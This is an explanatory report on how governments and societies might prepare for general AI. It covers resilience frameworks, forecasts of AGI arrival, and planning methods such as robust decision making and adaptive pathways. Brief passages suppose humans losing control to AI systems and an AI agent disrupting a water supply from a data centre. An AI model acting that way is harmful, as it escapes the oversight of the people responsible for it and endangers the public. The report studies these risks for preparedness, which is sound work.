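Bernardi and colleagues describe this as part of a repeating cycle. A society identifies and assesses the risks, does the same for possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. They call a society resilient if it goes through this cycle well. The cycle can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the link between an AI system and a harm is often harder to trace than the link between cigarettes and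 disease.

The framework helps identify gaps, but it does not show that a measure works, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that their examples do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks, describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. The framework is weakest where people might lose control to AI systems that make important decisions. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful systems from critical roles, which assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so. If they have lost that power, society must rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

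### RAND's division of labour

RAND researchers proposed more detailed divisions of labour in 2026. Sarma and colleagues focus mainly on producing knowledge. They want US government agencies to fund research and build their own expertise, and philanthropists to pay for what governments neglect. Academics would challenge forecasting models, and developers would share data and let outsiders test systems before release.

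Cibralic and colleagues cover business and civil society, drawing on published research, interviews and five crisis exercises. Developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI in high-risk settings would manage the technical dangers. Large customers, investors and insurers would reward safe products, for example by writing safety requirements into contracts. Employers, unions, charities and community organisations would plan for changes in work and help people get through local shocks.

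Jackson adds infrastructure operators and local government. Firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but may lack it for a data centre suspected of running an AI agent that is disrupting the local water supply. Many other customers may be using the same data centre. Jackson warns that unless emergency services and data centre operators have prepared together, they may not be able to work out in time what to switch off.

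One reason to give so much work to private groups is that national governments may not act. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that the US federal government is perceived as unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years, and they suggest concentrating on promising steps that do not need its involvement. ISDUS's *Beyond Regulation*, a commentary on the work by Cibralic and colleagues, mainly objects that their plan relies too heavily on the businesses that use AI and on voluntary company rules.

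Insurers and large customers can move sooner than Congress. But while an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous system, it cannot order anyone to shut it down. Officials can draft federal measures now, so that Congress has something to work from if it decides to act after a serious accident.

### Starting with international bodies

Jerome Glenn, who heads the think tank The Millennium Project, would put much more of the early effort into the United Nations. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, he expects governments and companies to produce many forms of AGI before 2030. He wants countries to begin immediately because international agreements take a long time.

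He proposes a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI to consider four steps. An observatory would track research and give governments early warnings. A certification system would set standards for safe AGI. A framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets common goals and leaves details for later, would define levels of risk and limits that developers must not cross. The UN would also study whether to create an AGI agency, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would also run their own licensing systems. The Millennium Project drew its list of possible rules and institutions from the answers of 55 experts and leaders, and a panel of 299 people from 47 countries then rated the proposals. The ratings don't show whether rival governments would accept them.

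Some critics call new UN bodies premature because nobody has yet established where the existing ones fall short. Glenn calls this objection short-sighted because nothing stops innovation while countries set up the new bodies. This fairly answers the worry about innovation, but it does not identify the gaps in the existing agencies.

Glenn's dates also may leave too little time for his largest proposals. He earlier estimated that a treaty would take at least ten years, which would be too long if AGI arrives before 2030. He accepts that political leaders would have to move at unprecedented speed. He also notes that people have understood the threat from climate change for decades without building a global system able to reverse it, which suggests that an early start is not enough. Tessari L'Allié, who also wants a global agreement, says that UN initiatives will only be as effective as member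 states make them. The observatory looks like the best place to begin, because a few willing governments could start it without a treaty, and its warnings would be useful on any timeline.

### Whether developers can plan impartially

Developers know the most about their systems and can hold a dangerous one back, so any serious plan has to include them. But they also have a financial interest in what the plan says. Tessari L'Allié concludes that the companies most likely to build AGI first are currently not trustworthy, citing poor cybersecurity and a culture of moving fast and breaking things.

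Sarma and colleagues give more specific examples. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking but released a substantially different version to the public. More generally, outside testers often find lower scores than developers report.

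These cases show developers making their products look better, which does not prove that they would misjudge a danger. A company that wants investment has a reason to exaggerate its AI's abilities, but it may play down a dangerous ability when it talks to a regulator, so outsiders cannot simply correct for a known bias.

It is reasonable for developers to supply the evidence and outsiders to judge it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and testing to be permanently based outside the developers. This works only if the outsiders have access to the systems and enough skilled staff to use that access.

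### Whether expert planning needs a public mandate

Most preparation plans come from experts and more or less assume that general AI will arrive. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue it at all. They worry that unless the public shapes the work now, it will lose its chance to decide. Similarly, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that a group of public figures wants to ban superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in".

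Opinion surveys show support for oversight but not for any particular plan. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above." Of those who chose an institution, more than half preferred a multinational or a public-private partnership.

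Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrust every option, which would be worse for planners. The question was about who should run the systems, so the answers are only indirect evidence about who should oversee them.

Poll answers also depend on what people think they would have to give up. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, an American poll, 83% supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. When asked to choose between international coordination and full American control of the country's AI, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose control.

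Tessari L'Allié wants nationwide consultations on the main decisions about AGI, and California has passed a law intended to make its public deliberation programme permanent. But he also warned in his October 2025 plan that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place, which might leave little time for consultation. Governments do not need a special mandate to hire experts or rehearse an emergency, because these are ordinary parts of their work. They need much clearer consent for measures that are hard to undo or that place heavy burdens on particular people, such as a new tax system or a decision to let AGI development go ahead. Because consultation on those measures takes time, governments have reason to start early.

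### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* defines middle powers as countries with substantial institutions and industry but no such capability. Middle powers have much to gain or lose from AI but do not control whether or how anyone builds it.

Some middle powers have tried to influence American developers through their own laws or by lobbying for a treaty. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that this is failing and cites the European Union's unpopular AI Act as the main example. Tessari L'Allié is more hopeful, and thinks Canada could be a neutral broker for global talks because it is unlikely to build AGI first.

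Writers at Forethought suggest that countries supplying chips or chipmaking equipment could also use that supply to bargain for access to the best American AI. Few other countries have anything comparable to offer. To make their demand credible, the suppliers might have to threaten to sell to China instead, which the writers admit is far outside what governments would now consider.

Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. This would give them more control, but the money would buy much less independence if general AI arrived before the models were ready. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends the more modest aim of having enough capacity to preserve some choice, without trying to match the United States or China or cutting off useful partnerships. One way to do this,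 according to *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), is to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain.

Preparing at home is a surer choice, and these countries may need it more than the United States does. Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that they cannot easily tax foreign AI companies. If jobs disappear and the profits go abroad, a government could lose income tax just as more people need benefits. A finance ministry can start looking for other revenue even if it has no influence over the developers.

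Countries can also share some of the work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Joint testing would be especially useful to governments that cannot hire enough experts on their own. For Europe, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preparedness report for the European Council, the body of EU leaders, ideally within six months. A report is a small step, but it doesn't require a frontier developer, agreement from Washington or Beijing, or a settled date for the arrival of general AI.

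## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

To judge whether a measure that takes ten years to put in place will be ready in time, a government needs to know how likely general AI is to arrive in each period. Forecasters try to estimate this by surveying experts, collecting predictions on public websites, projecting the growth of computing power, or extending trends in what AI can do. Nobody can check their dates for general AI until it arrives, but many of them have also predicted nearer events, and those predictions can be compared with what happened.

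### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey in late 2023. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. The rest may hold different views, since people who find the question exciting or frightening may be more likely to reply.

Some respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave probabilities for fixed dates. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour, compared with 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 average curve also put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 10%,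 which gets much less attention than the 50% date.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition, about as much as the 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047.

The survey's bigger problem now is its age. A journal published it in October 2025, but the respondents had answered two years earlier, when AI agents could do little useful work. In early 2026 it was still the latest large expert survey the RAND researchers could cite.

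In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which follows experts' views over time. A panel helps with a weakness of one-off surveys, in which the median may change only because different people replied.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% of respondents expected it by 2040. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their answers are good evidence of what people who follow AI risk closely believe, but not of what the whole field believes.

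### Forecasting platforms and computing power

Users of the website Metaculus publish probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcome is known. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's estimates for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even on questions that require the AI to have robotic skills. Users can change their forecasts whenever news arrives, which is an advantage over a survey. But their good scores come from other questions, and someone who predicts elections well may not be good at predicting a technology that has never existed.

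Models based on computing power are more explicit about their reasoning. They treat general AI as something developers can build once they can afford enough computation. The modeller estimates *R*, the computation needed to train such a system with today's methods, and looks for the first year *y* in which

$$S(y)\times H(y)\times A(y)\ \ge\ R$$

where *S* is what a developer will spend on one training run, *H* is how much computation a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 based *R* on comparisons with living things, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra's median at the time was about 2050, and two years later it was about 2040.

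*R* is mostly guesswork, but when growth is fast, even a large error in it shifts the forecast by only a few years. If the left-hand side grows tenfold a year, an *R* that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast three years too early. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the same error makes it about ten years too early. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on continued growth, which Sarma and colleagues warn could be interrupted by a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash. In early 2026, they found that the central estimates from such models and from prediction markets were in the 2030s.

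### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, takes a more direct approach. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. The standard calculation assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

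$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore fails half of the five-hour tasks, so its horizon doesn't imply that it can take over a five-hour shift.

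According to METR (2026), the longest horizon in the original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it has since doubled faster, about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

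A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long tasks around the autumn of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, they would reach them in mid-2030.

The reliability of METR's time horizon trend is hard to judge, partly because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time matters more for forecasting, because at the current pace a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 moves the projected date by only about four months.

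A steady doubling of time horizons may also hide changes in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the models, two-minute tasks were nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Because some of the early growth was easier to achieve, forecasts that extrapolate from it may be too optimistic. However, the doubling time shortened after models had passed this easier range.

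The most serious doubt concerns the kind of work METR can measure. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has begun to test such work. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

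The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still falls short on most projects, and freelance projects come with a written brief, which many office tasks lack.

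### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts for the next few years depend largely on whether AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needed an outside check.

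METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

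Outsiders can't easily check that last figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Public numbers support the acceleration itself, but the estimate of AI's share of it rests mainly on METR's judgement.

If the estimate is right, it means more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose computing power supplied a share *s* of earlier progress and keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve faster by a factor of

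$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

This is 2.5 if *s* is a third and 3 if *s* is a half, in line with Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra allows for a wider range of 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms also requires experiments, which use computing power that extra labour cannot replace. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for discoveries getting harder raises the estimate to about tenfold.

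Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits the calculation, but the calculation is loose enough that many other numbers would fit too. For example, if experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the required gain would be 8- to 27-fold, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

Even a real tenfold gain might not lead to runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better models must supply more research labour, the labour must produce more research, and the research must produce better models. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second link, though it has not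 yet done so.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, and their median estimates were later, but many readers took the title as a firm prediction.

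A forecaster's most likely year for the arrival of general AI can differ from their median by years. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less than 10%. Then 2027 is the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that general AI will not arrive that year. News articles in early 2026 compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians and reported a bigger delay than the group had announced.

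AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of two members' median forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (before December) | 2029 | 2050 |
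| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a reconstruction from a 30% chance by 2040. Still, the two forecasters' dates started decades apart and became much closer, and both moved later during 2025. Their reasons were not all technical. Lifland recalls moving from 2038 to 2035 partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines, which is a reason not to count every forecaster in a small community as independent evidence.

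Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had done better than expected on METR's tasks, and coding agents had become popular very quickly.

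By August the group had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simple version assumes that *u* − 1, where *u* is the speed-up, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of two, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, *u* − 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would move to the spring of 2030.

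The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that this method gave similar dates to forecasts based on time horizons and company revenue. But the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human researchers in the world, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

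Their simpler calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date is February 2027. These results rely on much of the same evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's figures on its own staff and tasks, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Selecting runs that match 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate almost as a fact. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, which would make the February date much too early.

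Since August the group has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that expects delays from new regulation, a pause or a war over chip supplies has to add them to these dates itself.

### The record of past forecasts

Older predictions of human-level AI give little reason for confidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them, made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to interest people but too far off to be proved wrong soon. But forecasters in 1970 had no measured trends like METR's to work from, so their failures do not show that today's methods fail too.

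Forecasts of specific test scores can be checked sooner, and several recent ones have been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which paid forecasters predicted AI's performance a year ahead. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their central forecast was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge. Lifland made the same mistake, and later cited it as a reason for moving his forecast from 2060 to 2050.

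The 421 people in the AI Digest survey did better. Around the start of 2025 they predicted results for the end of that year:

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
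| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on mathematics, slightly too optimistic about software and too cautious about cybersecurity. Their revenue forecast missed by almost half, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" that year, which they had given only a 30% chance.

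Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on one-year forecasts as those who expected it later. Two people can agree that test scores will rise quickly but disagree about whether the tests capture most of what a job requires, so a good one-year record cannot establish whose date for general AI is right.

Forecasters can also correct themselves too soon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public result was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the January prediction now looks quite good.

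*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. This is a fairly small error for a scenario that many people had dismissed as wildly fast. METR's assessment suggests that AI's contribution to research may since have moved ahead of the scenario.

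Anthropic, an AI developer, has predicted AGI by early 2027, so its forecast can soon be checked. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would prove clearly wrong by mid-2027. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, did expect that systems by then would be able to complete a full day's engineering work more often than not. Public models have since passed a day's work on METR's tasks, but Anthropic's prediction is for something much more capable.

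Forecasts can also change the outcome. An early date may attract investors and push rivals to spend more, which makes that date more likely. It may also persuade governments to slow development. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates with a call for a pause. If governments and companies agreed to one, general AI could arrive much later than forecast without showing that the forecast had been wrong.

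### What a planner can take from the forecasts

Surveys, forecasting websites and computing-power models all moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and the measured abilities of AI systems have since risen quickly. These forecasts are not fully independent, because forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new AI systems. But the survey of AI researchers included many people outside the small group that writes about timelines, and its median also moved earlier.

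Forecasts define general AI differently, so planners should use the ones whose definition fits their problem. AGI as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it only has to do cognitive work, while high-level machine intelligence has to do every task, including physical ones. A ministry concerned about office jobs should therefore give the earlier forecasts more weight than a ministry concerned about jobs in care homes or on building sites should.

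None of this justifies planning for a single year. Within two years, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then part of the way back, and it may move again. A broad range of dates reflects the uncertainty better and is often enough to choose between measures. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to the 2023 survey, which put the chance of general AI by 2047 at 50%, and to a forecaster who puts it at 90%. The combined chance is 70%, so general AI would probably arrive by mid-century, but there would still be a 30% chance that it comes later or never.

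## Planning methods that do not depend on one forecast

To plan for emergencies, most governments rank dangers by how likely and how harmful they seem, then prepare for the ones at the top of the list. Predictions are not much help in planning for general AI, because a planner who sees a 70% chance that it arrives by mid-century and a 30% chance that it comes later or never still has to choose measures that make sense in both cases.

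Even a fairly good prediction can lead to a bad plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and Britain had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast "predict-then-act" planning with "monitor-and-adapt" planning, in which a government takes steps that help in many futures, decides in advance what to watch, and changes the plan as evidence comes in. Planners who work this way still predict, for example, which futures are possible and how quickly they could arrive, but they don't base the whole plan on a single prediction.

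### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe a method they developed at RAND for planning under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad they would be. All three apply to general AI. Even people who agree on when it will arrive may disagree about whether a world with little paid work would be a good one.

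Instead of looking for the best plan for the most likely future, planners look for one that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The planners list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, the ways they will measure success, and the relationships that connect all of these. For general AI, an action might be hiring testers, an uncertainty might be the speed of job losses, and a measure might be household income.
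2. A computer model combines each plan with each possible future. This produces hundreds to millions of scenarios.
3. The planners compare the plans and choose a candidate that does well in most scenarios.
4. They use the computer to search for futures in which the candidate fails, and ask critics to suggest surprises that the model left out.
5. They change the plan to deal with those failures, and search again.
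6. Once they can't improve it much further, they show decision-makers the futures in which it still does badly, so that everyone knows what they are betting against.

Lempert and colleagues applied this to the question of how the world economy could grow through the 21st century without ruining the environment. They tested fixed policies, ranging from staying the course to a crash effort, and found none of them robust. They then tried plans that set ten-year pollution targets and adjust policy every year to meet them. The most promising plan also let governments relax the target if it became too expensive, which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call a "safety valve" in *Shaping the Future*. This plan did well across a wide range of futures and under four different ways of valuing the results.

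Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prove that one plan beats another in every possible future. It also depends heavily on the range of futures in the model. The researchers think leaving out an important future is worse than including a few impossible ones, because planners can remove an implausible scenario when they notice it.

This is a bigger problem for general AI than for pollution, where the researchers could start with plenty of data and existing computer models. Nobody has a tested model of how a treaty would change the chance of an AI catastrophe, and running a million scenarios through a bad model would mostly make the answer look more precise. For now, planners may gain more from regularly searching for futures in which a plan would fail, which they can do with a list and a few colleagues who will keep challenging the plan.

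### A worked example of regret

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, the difference between how a plan turns out in a given future and how the best available plan for that future would have turned out. For plan *j* in future *f*,

$$\text{Regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'}\big[\text{Performance}(j',f)\big]-\text{Performance}(j,f)$$

If the planner measures costs instead of performance, the regret is the plan's cost minus the lowest cost any plan achieves in that future.

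The table below compares three plans for general AI. The costs are illustrative and include both the measures and the harm that general AI does despite them. Regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Arrives in 2030 | Arrives in 2045 | Arrives after 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (55) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 55 |
| Build capacity now | 60 (15) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 15 |
| Full emergency measures now | 45 (0) | 20 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |

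Building capacity has the smallest worst regret, and the planner can find this out without putting a probability on any of the dates. Someone who is willing to use probabilities may prefer another plan. Here are the expected costs for a person who thinks general AI is probably close and for one who thinks it is probably far away:

| Probabilities of 2030, 2045 and after 2070 | Wait | Build capacity | Full measures |
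|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| 0.02, 0.10, 0.88 | 6 | 7.1 | 29.3 |

The first person should choose full emergency measures and the second person should wait, but building capacity is a fairly close second choice for both. It leaves the first person 7 worse off than their favourite plan would, and the second person about 1 worse off. If the two have to agree, building capacity is the obvious compromise, since each would lose far more by accepting the other's first choice.

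Planners can also calculate how far the probabilities would have to move to change which plan is best. Suppose a planner gives the last column a 30% chance. Building capacity then has the lowest expected cost unless the chance of arrival in 2030 is above 55%. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 50% don't need to settle their disagreement to choose between these three plans.

The result is more sensitive to the costs. The table assumes that capacity a government starts building now will help a good deal in 2030. If most of it came too late, and the cost in that future were more than 75 instead of 60, full emergency measures would have the smaller worst regret. So the important disagreement may be about how fast a government can hire and train people, which is much easier to investigate than when general AI will arrive.

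If planners choose the plan with the smallest worst regret, adding a plan they would reject can, oddly, change which of the others they choose. Suppose somebody adds a fourth plan, a wartime mobilisation that costs 10 if general AI arrives in 2030, 60 if it arrives in 2045 and 80 if it arrives after 2070. Its worst regret is 80, so planners following the rule would reject it. But it lowers the best achievable cost in 2030 from 45 to 10. This raises the worst regret of building capacity from 15 to 50, but that of full emergency measures only from 30 to 35. Full emergency measures now have the smallest worst regret, although neither plan has changed. An official who wants a particular result could get it by proposing an extreme plan that nobody intends to carry out.

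Lempert and colleagues describe other problems with the rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage discussed in the 1950s. It can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and people in a group can manipulate the result by misreporting how much weight they give to each future. For this reason, planners using robust decision making look at regret across the whole range of futures, not just the single largest regret, and discuss which bad cases they can accept. This is sensible, but it still requires judgement about what is likely.

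### Adaptive pathways and the Dutch lakes

Robust decision making helps planners choose a plan, but they also need to know when to change it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for this and illustrates it with the water supply of the Netherlands.

One planning method starts from the fact that most policies work only up to a point. A dike that is high enough today will be too low after a certain rise in sea level. A policy's tipping point is the set of conditions under which it stops meeting its goals, and its sell-by date is the time when those conditions arrive. Only the sell-by date depends on how fast the world changes, so planners can agree on the tipping point while they still disagree about the date.

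The method has ten steps. Planners describe the system and define success, then compare possible futures with their goals to find the gaps. They list actions that could close the gaps and estimate when each action would stop working (its sell-by date). They join the actions into pathways, each of which switches to a new action when the old one stops working, and pick a few pathways they prefer. They choose signposts (developments to monitor) and triggers (signpost values at which a stated action or review begins). Finally, they write the plan, carry out its first actions and keep monitoring.

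In the Dutch example, success meant no floods and enough fresh water for a hundred years, with a shortage at most about once a decade. The scenarios for 2100 had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres and the population, then 16 million, ending up anywhere from 12 to 24 million. Much of the country draws on a large lake, the IJsselmeer, in dry periods. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing policy would be enough for about 30 years, and considered what could follow it:

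| Action | Estimated sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake slightly, with existing infrastructure | 2050 to 2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050 to 2070 |
| Raise the lake further and adapt the infrastructure | 2070 to 2090 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 |

The pathways form something like a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as stations where planners have to switch to another action. People who trust government to control the water, people who want to protect nature and people who prefer markets chose different routes, but they could agree on the first steps. The government could begin by managing the lake's level more flexibly and using water more efficiently.

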